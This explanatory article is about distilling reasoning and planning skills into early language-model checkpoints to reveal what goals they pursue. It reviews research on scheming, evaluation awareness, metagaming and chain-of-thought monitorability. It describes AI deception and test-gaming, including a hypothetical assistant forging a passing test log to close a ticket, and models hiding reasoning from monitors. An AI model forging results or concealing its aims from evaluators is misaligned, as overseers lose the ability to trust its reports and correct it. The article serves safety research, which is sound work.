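# Distilling reasoning and planning skills into early checkpoints to see what goals they pursue

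## Checkpoints, distillation and what is meant by a model's goal

A large language model is a program that predicts text. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some point in training. Developers keep checkpoints so they can resume training after a crash, and researchers use them to follow how a model changes as it learns.

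Distilling reasoning and planning skills into an early checkpoint is a proposed way to find out what a model would pursue if it could plan. A model saved early in training may already lean towards some outcomes but lack the skill to bring them about. Researchers would train that model to imitate records of a stronger model reasoning and acting as an agent, then observe what it does. No published experiment has carried out the whole procedure, so the evidence comes from studies of its parts.

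A hypothetical AI assistant handles a company's support tickets and favours finishing tasks over telling the truth. One ticket closes only when a log records that a software test passed, and the test fails for a reason the assistant cannot fix. To finish anyway, the assistant would have to find out which log the ticket system reads, write a false pass into that log, and then submit the ticket. It cannot plan three steps ahead, so it runs the test, sees the failure and reports it. Anyone watching would think the assistant is honest, because its behaviour does not reveal its preference for finishing tasks.

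### The training stages

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the compute. The model is trained to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. At each position, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists 21 checkpoints from the pretraining of one Olmo 3 model, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each step is one update of the weights, and the checkpoints run from step 0, before any learning, to step 1,413,814.

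A pretraining checkpoint does little except continue text. Given the support ticket, it might write a sensible reply or another ticket. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion weights from scratch. They found that its pretraining checkpoints could not reliably follow instructions to answer a question, so the researchers had to put eight worked examples in front of each problem. Even then, the checkpoint saved after 4 billion tokens solved only about 2% of grade-school maths problems on the first attempt.

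Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage of the same next-token prediction on text rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Even a short stage can have a large effect. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 100 billion tokens of midtraining, under 2% of the total, raised the average maths score of a model with 7 billion weights from 23.5 to 59.8. The training mix deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces. A modern "base" model, the product of these first stages, has therefore often seen a good deal of reasoning, which is a problem for anyone who wants a model from before it learned to reason.

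Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on requests paired with good responses, again with cross-entropy. According to *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes the training of a model named Evon, SFT teaches a fluent base model to follow a request, produce a final answer, call tools and keep up a conversation. SFT is often followed by preference tuning, which takes a better and a worse response to the same request and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.

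In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts and a program or another model scores them, so the model has no correct answer to copy. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) had their model write eight responses to each prompt and checked each one against the prompt's instructions. The update makes responses that scored above their group's average more probable and those below it less probable.

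How much each stage adds depends on the skill. After SFT, the Olmo 3 reasoning model with 7 billion weights solved 57.6% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Preference tuning raised this to 62.7%, and RL to 64.6%. On a test of following precise instructions, the model scored 77.9 after SFT, 75.9 after preference tuning and 88.2 after RL.

For this reason, an "early checkpoint" here means one saved before the stage that would normally supply the skill in question. For competition mathematics, the pretrained Olmo 3 model is early, but the checkpoint saved just before RL (the pre-RL checkpoint) hardly is. A pre-RL checkpoint may be a raw text predictor or a practised assistant, depending on which stages come before RL. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes the stages of several open models. Apertus 1.5 goes through RL before preference tuning, and one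 branch of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to RL, without SFT.

A lineage is the chain of checkpoints that come from a single starting set of weights. A saved checkpoint need not be an ancestor of the publicly released model. For example, Evon's developers threw away one continuation of SFT after finding an error in how they had split the data, and resumed with a rebuilt curriculum.

### Reasoning text and agent records

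A chain of thought is the text a model writes on the way to an answer, and writing it can help the model compute that answer. The transformer, the network design behind these models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. A later token needs a layer to read an earlier token's result, so a result that forms in the upper layers can be passed on only a few times within the model's internal state. If the model writes the result down, it can read it again from the first layer. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models pursue long tasks in a similar way. At each step, the model re-reads the task in the prompt, compares it with the progress visible in the text so far, and works on what remains.

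An agent record extends this to action by alternating observations, plans and tool calls. For the ticket, the observation might be the output of the failed test, the plan might be a few lines about what to try next, and the tool call might be a command to open a file, whose contents become the next observation. Many papers call these records "trajectories".

*General agents contain world models* (2025) offers a way to measure how far ahead a plan reaches. It treats a simple goal as a desired state of the world and a sequential goal as an ordered list of sub-goals. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. In the example, forging the log has depth three, but the assistant can manage a depth of only one or perhaps two.

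### Distillation and its two losses

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or next-token probabilities of another, the teacher. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* argues that this recovers most or all of a stronger model's performance with little compute, and that distilling RL-learned skills back into the original base model takes far less compute than the RL did. These claims are informed judgements rather than measurements. Distillation is already routine. Olmo 3's SFT was a form of it, since much of the reasoning in its 2.3 million examples came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

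With the simpler loss, the teacher writes the text and the student learns to predict it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\log \pi_S^{\theta}(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}), \qquad y \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the teacher's response, which is $L$ tokens long; $y_n$ is its $n$-th token and $y_{<n}$ is the tokens before that. $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S^{\theta}$ are the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities, and $\theta$ is the student's weights. This is the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining, computed on text the teacher generated.

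The alternative has the student write and the teacher grade every position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\sum_{v \in V}\pi_S^{\theta}(v \mid x, y_{<n})\,\log\frac{\pi_S^{\theta}(v \mid x, y_{<n})}{\pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<n})}, \qquad y \sim \pi_S^{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)$$

$V$ is the vocabulary, the set of all tokens, and $v$ is one of them. The inner sum is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero only when they match. In both cases, training averages the loss over many prompts.

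In the ticket example, the report so far reads "The test has", and we assume that only "passed" or "failed" can follow. The teacher gives "failed" a probability of 0.9, while the student is split evenly. If the teacher writes "failed", the student's cross-entropy penalty is −ln 0.5, about 0.69. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), about 0.51. Either way, the update moves the student towards "failed". Neither formula has a term that separates knowing how to write a report from choosing to write a true one, so a teacher's dispositions can pass to the student along with its skills, which is called leakage.

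The divergence above weights each token by the student's probability (reverse KL), so the loss is high where the student assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Forward KL weights by the teacher's probability instead, so the loss is high where the student assigns low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Cross-entropy averaged over enough teacher-written text equals forward KL plus a constant that does not depend on the student.

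Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, independently varied who writes the text and the direction of the KL divergence. They distilled teachers with 8 billion weights into students with 1 billion on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. The best average accuracy was nearly the same whether the student wrote the text (72%) or the teacher did (73%). Accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% in every setting with forward KL, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. How much the student forgot depended mostly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Scores on seven unrelated benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at a rate five times higher. The lower rate is presumably better for adding a skill without changing anything else, although those benchmarks measure skills, and a disposition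 could change without affecting the scores.

The losses also have different requirements. Cross-entropy needs only the teacher's text, while the divergence needs the teacher's probabilities and a shared vocabulary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) paired models from different families and had to restrict the loss to tokens on which the two vocabularies agree. This problem doesn't arise between checkpoints from the same lineage. Liu and colleagues used reverse KL on student-written text to distill what their model had learned in RL into the checkpoint from just before RL. This is one part of the proposed test, but their aim was performance, so they measured skills and not goals.

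### Skill, disposition and goal

A skill is the ability to do something when trying. A disposition is a stable tendency to choose some outcomes over others when able to bring about either. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, draw a similar line between capabilities and propensities, and give it a mathematical form. With $\sigma$ for a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, they model the chance of success at a task of difficulty $b$ as $\sigma(a(c-b))$, where $c$ is the system's capability and $a$ sets the steepness. More capability never hurts. For a propensity $p$ they multiply a rising curve by a falling one,

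$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma(a(p-b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u-p)),$$

so that success is likely only between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. In their illustration, a system with a liking for red must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue one 101, the slightest bias costs it the better pot; if the blue one holds 200, only a strong bias does. The system can count money perfectly well in both cases. Their "propensity" also covers matters of style, which makes it wider than "disposition" here.

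The words "when able to bring about either" matter because the ticket assistant never had a dishonest way of finishing within its reach, so its honest reports are no evidence of a disposition to honesty. Dispositionalists in the philosophy of mind would allow us to say that it favours finishing even if it has never acted on that preference. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, on this view, to desire something is to have suitable dispositions across actual and possible circumstances, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking.

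That permission is easy to abuse. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that behavioural definitions of goals fail when a goal is out of reach, because then no action serves it better than any other. A mouse wandering at random in a grid without cheese behaves just like one pursuing cheese, and by the same reasoning any agent would count as pursuing anything it cannot influence. Evidence for a dormant preference therefore has to come from choices the model can already make, or from what it does once it has the missing skill. If the assistant learned to plan from records of unrelated tasks and then forged the log, that would be goal expression, meaning behaviour that reveals a disposition through planning and action.

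A single forgery would still prove little. When an observer sees only behaviour, "goal" should mean a pattern of choices that holds when the means, the wording and the obstacles change. An evaluator could put the test result in a database instead of a file, ask for the ticket to be "resolved" instead of "closed", or write-protect the log, then check whether the assistant still gets the ticket closed. If it forges only when told to do whatever it takes, it may just be following instructions. It also helps to include a version in which forgery would achieve nothing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar test of an agent in a grid. When a locked door stood in the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, the key was useless but its presence still altered the agent's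 path, an effect that success with the locked door could not have revealed.

Some philosophers hold that behaviour is never enough and that a goal requires an inner representation. Sen Sharma and colleagues looked for one in a coding model with 32 billion weights. They could recover a description of the next sub-task from 122 of its attention heads (the components that read earlier text) over 90% of the time, three tokens before the code for it began. When they transplanted the same signal into a program in another language, it usually triggered the same operation in different code. This is good evidence that models can represent an end separately from the means, but the prompt had stated each of those ends. A preference left by training has no such statement in the prompt for the heads to read, and the experiment does not show where in the model it would be stored.

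In the same study, Sen Sharma and colleagues found that models of the size they examined do not robustly pursue a goal when they meet an unexpected obstacle, even if the prompt states the goal explicitly. Persistence is therefore partly a skill. An assistant that gives up when a log is write-protected may give little weight to closing the ticket, or it may lack the skill to find another way.

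## Why give an early checkpoint skills it has not yet learned

The ticket assistant reported the failed test because it could not plan a forgery. If its developers keep training it until it can, it may still report the failure, but now because it suspects that a safety researcher set up a ticket that closes only when an easily edited log shows a pass. The weak model and the finished one would then behave the same way, and neither would give good evidence of how the model weighs honesty against closing tickets.

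*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes an extreme case of the finished model's problem, a "schemer" that performs well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer needs situational awareness, meaning that it knows it is a model and how people train and test it. It would behave well on any test of its motives that it recognised. In *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, Carlsmith borrows the name "King Lear problem" for this, after the king who learned what his daughters were like only once he had handed over his power. Nobody can safely stage the situation that matters most, in which the model really could escape control.

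Milder versions already trouble evaluators. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that if a model recognises a test and acts on that knowledge, its test results might no longer predict its behaviour in real use. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes an experiment in which a model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed its reasoning about being evaluated.

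Distilling skills into an early checkpoint would, if it worked, give it the ability to plan before training has taught it much about tests.

### The argument in four premises

For the window to exist, and for the view through it to be worth having, four things must be true:

1. The checkpoint already has dispositions that would steer its planning.
2. Training can add the skills without replacing those dispositions.
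3. The student cannot yet conceal its aims.
4. What the student pursues bears on the later model.

If the assistant never preferred finishing tasks to being honest, teaching it to plan will not reveal such a preference. Apollo Research doubts that scheming arises in pretraining, though a preference for finishing tasks requires much less of a model than scheming does. If training the assistant to plan overwrites its dispositions, a forgery may reflect the teacher model instead. This is a real concern because *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces preserved a model's earlier behaviour less well than the other ways of teaching reasoning it compared. And if later training removes the preference, the test will have described a model that nobody deploys. Carlsmith points out that, before a model has situational awareness, training penalises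 a schemer's goals whenever they reduce its reward.

Concealment is different because it casts doubt only on results that show no misbehavior. A student that forges the log in front of the evaluator is evidently not hiding the forgery, but if it reports the failure honestly, the evaluator needs some reason to believe that it isn't just acting honest for the evaluation.

### Why the student might be unable to hide

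To hide a preference for finishing tasks, the assistant would have to recognise the test, work out what the evaluator hopes to see, and have a motive to leave this ticket open for the sake of something later. It would also have to keep all of this out of its written reasoning. Planning skill helps with only some of these requirements.

Carlsmith responds to the King Lear problem by proposing to study the components of scheming separately, in models that do not yet combine them. Carlsmith lists three: situational awareness, goals that reach beyond the episode (the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well), and a strategy of scoring well in training to gain power. In one suggested experiment, which is close to the proposed test, researchers would train a model without situational awareness on episodes of different lengths, then see how far into the future its goals reach.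 Carlsmith adds that this may need more capable models than earlier experiments used, because the model must be able to consider giving up some gold coins now for more later.

A model that can reason about future coins but does not know it is in training may be hard to find, because the two kinds of knowledge tend to develop together. Distilling reasoning skills into an early checkpoint is one way to make such a model. Carlsmith suggests moving training on human feedback to earlier stages, to shape a model's goals before it develops situational awareness, but he does not suggest this kind of distillation.

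Apollo Research reached a similar conclusion in 2026 through its work on auditing. It argued for "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine intermediate checkpoints, training data and the developer's decisions as well as the finished model. According to Apollo, a scheming checkpoint escapes detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to form good hypotheses about what it would have done in other circumstances.

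Apollo expects a misaligned model to learn to be covert through practice. It would first misbehave openly, be penalized, and so learn what its developers watch for. Apollo doubts that a model could become covert just by reasoning hard during a single task, because general reasoning wouldn't give it a stable misaligned goal or an accurate picture of its overseers. A student model that learned to plan from another model's records has not had this practice. Apollo thinks it somewhat more likely than not that scheming would be detectable at some point in post-training (the stages after pretraining) and much harder to detect in the final checkpoint. That estimate is about ordinary checkpoints rather than distilled ones, and about a kind of model that Apollo says has not yet appeared in the wild.

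There is firmer evidence on whether a model can reason without writing its reasoning down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that lower perplexity in the base model correlates with better unwritten reasoning. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss. A model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this relationship. Perplexity falls during pretraining, so an early checkpoint should be poor at unwritten reasoning, and any elaborate deception would mostly have to pass through text that an evaluator can read.

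A pre-RL checkpoint does not offer this protection. It had the same pretraining as the finished model, so it may already have much of that model's ability to reason without writing the reasoning out. Anyone who relies on the finding has to use a checkpoint from partway through pretraining as the student.

A student might also write its reasoning down but disguise it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) tested 13 models on instructions about their own chains of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain keyword. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Telling them they were being monitored raised compliance only slightly. Larger models complied more often, which is a reason to use a small student.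 However, writing in lowercase is only a stand-in for disguising reasoning, and the study did not use models with misaligned goals to hide.

### What the teacher's records may bring with them

The student learns to plan from a teacher, and a teacher that plans well has usually been through a lot of RL. RL can teach a model about tests as well as tasks.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied OpenAI's o3 model during RL training aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also tracked metagaming, their broader term for reasoning about graders, rewards or oversight outside the scenario's story. For example, a model given an impossible coding task reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after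 it submitted its answer. Metagaming increased even in settings where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

Records for teaching planning would come mostly from ordinary capability tasks. On those tasks, o3's mentions of alignment tests stayed at zero throughout, which is reassuring for distillation. But metagaming increased on capability tasks too, so the records could still teach a student to look for the grader. Filtering them would be laborious, because the model had come to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was overseeing it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot these terms, which a keyword filter looking for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed.

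Distilled students can use their teacher's patterns of reasoning on questions that were not in the training examples. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compared how probable each sentence in students' answers to new questions was under the teacher and under the student before distillation, and found that some sentences came primarily from the teacher. The study covered reasoning in general, so we are inferring that a teacher's suspicion that it is being tested would transfer the same way, but nothing in the mechanism would obviously prevent it.

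Alignment fine-tuning, like RL, can teach a model to say when it thinks it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures showing that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this rose from 20% to 80% over training. In a talk, Hobbhahn attributes most of that rise to alignment fine-tuning. A teacher model can therefore pick up the habit from either RL or alignment fine-tuning.

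The student may be able to distinguish tests from real use even without a teacher. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) took 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether they announced a real user or an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference in a model's internal activity between the two. They then used that average to sort real user conversations from benchmark questions. This worked to some extent even on the Olmo 3 base models, worked better after supervised fine-tuning, and changed little with later training. Over 99% of the base models' answers showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested.

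The internal signal might reflect the format of the prompt rather than awareness of being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that standard probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, labelled over 94% of deployment prompts in benchmark format as tests. Heidari and colleagues' comparison could have the same problem, because a maths problem looks quite different from a user's chat. Still, pretraining text now includes plenty of public writing about how companies test their models, and a base model may have learned something from it.

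Distillation could also make a student better at disguising its reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that both RL and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. In OpenAI's earlier study, however, control fell more than tenfold as an Olmo 3 model with 7 billion weights went through RL on mathematics. RL on a single subject may affect control differently from broader RL, but the finding about model-generated data is the one that applies to the student, because it learns from a teacher's records.

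Apollo lists repeated distillation from models with illegible or unfaithful chains of thought among the mistakes that would make scheming harder to see. Newer models seem to be worse teachers in this respect. The September 2026 commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. An older teacher that writes out its reasoning in full may be preferable, even if it plans less well.

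None of this makes the student a competent deceiver. While o3's metagaming rose, its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated with no significant net change. One of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests gives the model a log of readings that exceed a limit and strongly pushes it towards a goal that honest logging would harm. On this test, a checkpoint from late in the capabilities RL showed metagaming in 54.9% of samples but still took the misaligned action in 95.2%.

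It is fairly plausible that an early student cannot hide its aims skillfully and consistently, but less certain that it has no idea it is being tested. An evaluator can measure whether distillation makes the student better at recognizing tests. In a simple method described in the AI Security Institute's case study, the evaluator shows the model the transcript after a task and asks whether it came from an evaluation. If the student answers correctly much more often than the original checkpoint did, its seemingly honest reports deserve less trust.

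### Watching checkpoints without teaching them

A simpler plan is to test the checkpoints as they are. Apollo calls this "checkpoint evals" and recommends that developers start immediately, using tests that outsiders supply. The tests can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. This plan uses no teacher model whose traits could leak into the checkpoint, and the model tested is an actual earlier version of the finished one.

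In the o3 work, the deployed model showed metagaming in only 2.7% of samples on the log test and misbehaved in 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether it had learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop mentioning the grader. Someone who tested only the deployed model would have seen good results and had no reason to raise this question.

Observation alone misses the case that motivates the proposal, in which a model has a preference but lacks the skill to act on it. The ticket assistant would look honest at every checkpoint until it learned to plan. In ordinary training, the RL that helps teach it to plan would also reward some outcomes over others and teach it about graders. If the assistant then forged the log, nobody could tell whether it had favoured finishing tasks all along or had acquired that preference while learning to plan.

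How much that matters depends on where bad goals come from. Apollo considers RL on long tasks the most plausible source. In that case, a pre-RL student would not yet have the bad goals, and watching the RL checkpoints is a better use of effort. Apollo's next candidate is that post-training selects a misaligned character that the pretrained model could already play. Distillation might bring that character out sooner, though the choice of records might itself select the character. Apollo thinks pretraining itself is the least likely source. It sees no reason to expect that scheming from pretraining could be detected without much better tools for reading a model's internals, because the model would have no chain of thought in which the scheming could appear. Teaching such a model to plan in writing might give it one. The proposed test would therefore add most in the cases that Apollo considers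 less probable.

The two approaches are not rivals in practice. An evaluator needs the untouched checkpoint's results anyway, as a baseline for the student's.

### Whether anyone has run the whole experiment

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that distils planning into an early checkpoint and then tests which goals it pursues. Several projects have done the first step to improve performance. *Let It Flow* (2025) added a stage of agent training to a pretrained model before its supervised fine-tuning and RL. The stage began with about 500 billion tokens of code and reasoning data, and one of its stated purposes was to teach the model to "maintain goals over time". The paper treated this as a skill and did not examine which goals the model would choose to maintain. Liu and colleagues distilled RL-learned skills into a pre-RL checkpoint, but they also measured only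 skills.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) suggests that a checkpoint can be too early for this method. Its developers gave the same introductory agent training to a competing Qwen base model and to a checkpoint of their own that had trained on reasoning but not on tool-use data. Their checkpoint did substantially worse on most agent benchmarks. The two models differed in other ways, but adding agent data to pretraining closed much of the gap. A checkpoint early enough to have little capacity for concealment may also be unable to learn planning.

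Other studies have tracked models across checkpoints without adding skills. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested nine checkpoints from five stages of pretraining on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, to see which agent skills improved and when, but it did not look for goals. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied misaligned behaviour in a model that was acquiring its skills through RL.

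Outside researchers could try the combination, since the Olmo 3 checkpoints are public. A developer may already have tried it privately. Apollo notes that developers assess their own training runs to varying degrees, and they do not publish everything they find.

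## Whether an early checkpoint can be taught to reason and plan

An early pretraining checkpoint is the least likely to hide anything, but it has also learned the least. How hard it is to teach reasoning and planning depends on what the checkpoint has already learned. If it occasionally does these things well, training can make those rare successes common. If it lacks part of the skill, or never puts the parts together, training has to teach what is missing.

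Suppose a user asks the ticket assistant to correct a wrong entry in whichever log the ticket system reads. The request is legitimate, but carrying it out takes the same steps as the forgery. If the assistant succeeds in one run out of fifty, training on a modest number of teacher records might make it succeed reliably. If it never succeeds, the records also have to teach it the method. That probably takes more training and changes the weights more, which increases the risk of overwriting the dispositions the test is meant to reveal.

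The test can also start earlier if training can teach a checkpoint to plan, rather than only elicit an ability it already has. If training can only elicit planning, the experimenter has to wait until the checkpoint has learned to plan during pretraining, and by then it may have learned about evaluations too.

### Counting rare successes

Researchers sample many answers to the same problem to check whether a checkpoint has any ability that training could draw out. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over a set of problems. A checkpoint with a 2% chance on every problem has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@32 of 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. A checkpoint that always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the others also has a pass@1 of 2%, but its pass@32 is still 2%. The first checkpoint can produce correct answers for training to reinforce on every problem,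 while the second can do so only on the 2% it already solves.

In practice, researchers draw $n$ answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With four answers, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Someone who answers a yes-or-no question 32 times by flipping a coin will almost certainly be right at least once.

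In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 17,000 worked examples from DeepSeek R1. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. The model had already finished pretraining and instruction tuning, so much of the ability was probably there before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also compared several fine-tuned models with the originals on olympiad problems, and found that fine-tuning did about as well as taking the best of 2 to 16 answers from the original model. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts each, and gained very little from the same examples.

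### Grade-school maths after 4 billion tokens

Bansal and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on how early a checkpoint can learn to reason. They pretrained their model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained separate copies of each checkpoint by imitation of worked solutions, by RL that rewarded correct final answers, and by imitation followed by RL.

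On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, RL raised the pass@1 of the checkpoint saved at 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18%. For checkpoints saved at 10 billion tokens or later, RL alone roughly matched imitation followed by RL, even though it used no worked solutions. RL alone also beat imitation alone on pass@1 when the imitation data had one solution per problem.

The proposed test relies on imitation because RL could itself teach the student to prefer some outcomes. Imitation did much better with more varied data. The dataset has about 23 solutions per problem, and a student trained on all of them overtook the RL student on pass@8 and pass@32. Bansal and colleagues consider it unrealistic to collect so many solutions for most training, since somebody has to write them or pay for a strong model to generate them. A distillation experiment, however, already has a teacher that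 can generate them.

After imitation, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, so it was concentrating probability on solutions the model could already find. When the researchers skipped imitation and applied RL directly to a checkpoint, both scores rose. They suggest this is because a model that has not seen the solutions has to discover new ways of reasoning. If so, even an early checkpoint can gain abilities that were very hard to find in its earlier answers.

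The 18% figure comes from successful runs. For some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL failed with certain random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in a training run. In one failed run at 4 billion tokens, the training reward looked almost the same as in a successful run, but the reward on held-out problems stalled at 10%, the amount given for a correctly formatted answer. The model had learned the answer format, but its pass@32 on GSM8K was lower than before training. The proposed test therefore needs several students trained from the same checkpoint, because a single one might be a failed run.

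Competition problems from the MATH dataset were harder to teach. RL still helped, but less than imitation, and it never matched imitation followed by RL at any point in pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried a model four times larger, which started from a higher score but gained no more from RL. When they added 10 billion tokens of maths-heavy text to the pretraining of the original-sized model, RL produced much larger gains and matched imitation. The number of tokens a checkpoint was trained on is therefore a poor guide to whether it is ready, because the content of those tokens matters a great deal.

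Imitation also lowered scores on six benchmarks unrelated to maths by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL left them almost unchanged. The learning rate may explain some of this difference, because it was 40 times higher in the imitation runs than in the RL runs, and Piskorz and colleagues found that forgetting depends mostly on the learning rate. Bansal and colleagues also tried computing an imitation update and an RL update at every step and averaging the two. This preserved the general scores and gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, though pass@1 was lower. None of these benchmarks measures a disposition, but the drop in scores shows that learning arithmetic by imitation changed much more in the model than its ability to do arithmetic.

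### Having the parts without the whole

A checkpoint may be able to open a file, search it and edit a line, but still be unable to correct the right log. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring individual steps and complete solutions separately before any training. "Primitive coverage" is how reliably the model carries out each step when told which step to take and given the right starting point. "Full-solution support" is how often the model produces a complete solution within a practical number of attempts. If both are high, RL only has to strengthen what the model can already do. If the model can do the steps but never produces a complete solution, it has to learn to combine them. If it can't do some of the steps, it needs more teaching before RL can do much.

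Qu tested this with two invented operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Three small language models learned each operation separately, and Qu then trained some copies on 100 or 300 worked examples that mixed the two. Every copy then went through the same RL. The table shows pass@1 on 150 new mixed problems, before and after RL.

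| Mixed examples seen | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

All three models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own. Without mixed examples, none of them solved any test problem in 64 attempts, and RL did not improve the two Qwen models. A hundred mixed examples were enough for RL to start working. Gemma improved under RL without any. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 RL training problems at least once in 64 attempts, so there were successes to reinforce even though none had appeared on the test problems.

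The scores before RL matter most for distillation because they show the effect of imitation alone. After training on 300 examples, Qwen3-1.7B went from never solving a mixed problem to solving three quarters of them on the first attempt. Imitation can therefore teach a student a combination of skills it never showed before, at least when the skills are this simple. The students were ordinary pretrained models, and were "early" only in that they had not been taught two operations.

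### Learning to look ahead in chess

Chess is a closer match to planning, because a good move depends on what follows it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, on records of human games. The models then learned by imitation to write out a search before choosing a move. To produce the searches, a model with 200 million weights sampled several continuations from a position, and the best one became the answer to copy. The smaller models were therefore imitating a larger model's search, so this is a small-scale version of distilling planning into pretraining checkpoints. The models were then trained with RL and rewarded only if they found every move of a puzzle's solution.

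At every model size, checkpoints with more pretraining did better after imitation. Lower pretraining loss went with higher accuracy after RL, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99 in absolute value, depending on the amount of RL. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL, while weakly pretrained ones gained little. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a language model with 1 billion weights on maths, starting from 14 checkpoints taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining.

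This creates a trade-off for the proposed test. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss would learn best, but they also tend to be better at reasoning without writing it down, so they can hide more of their thinking. A later checkpoint is also presumably a better stand-in for the finished model, which is another reason to wait. A reasonable compromise is to use the earliest checkpoint that can learn to carry out the plans in question.

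Immediately after imitation training, the chess models that wrote out searches had a lower pass@1 than those trained only on the correct moves, although the searches improved pass@16 for larger models. Shen and colleagues suggest that predicting the opponent's replies was part of the problem, because supplying the true replies raised pass@1.

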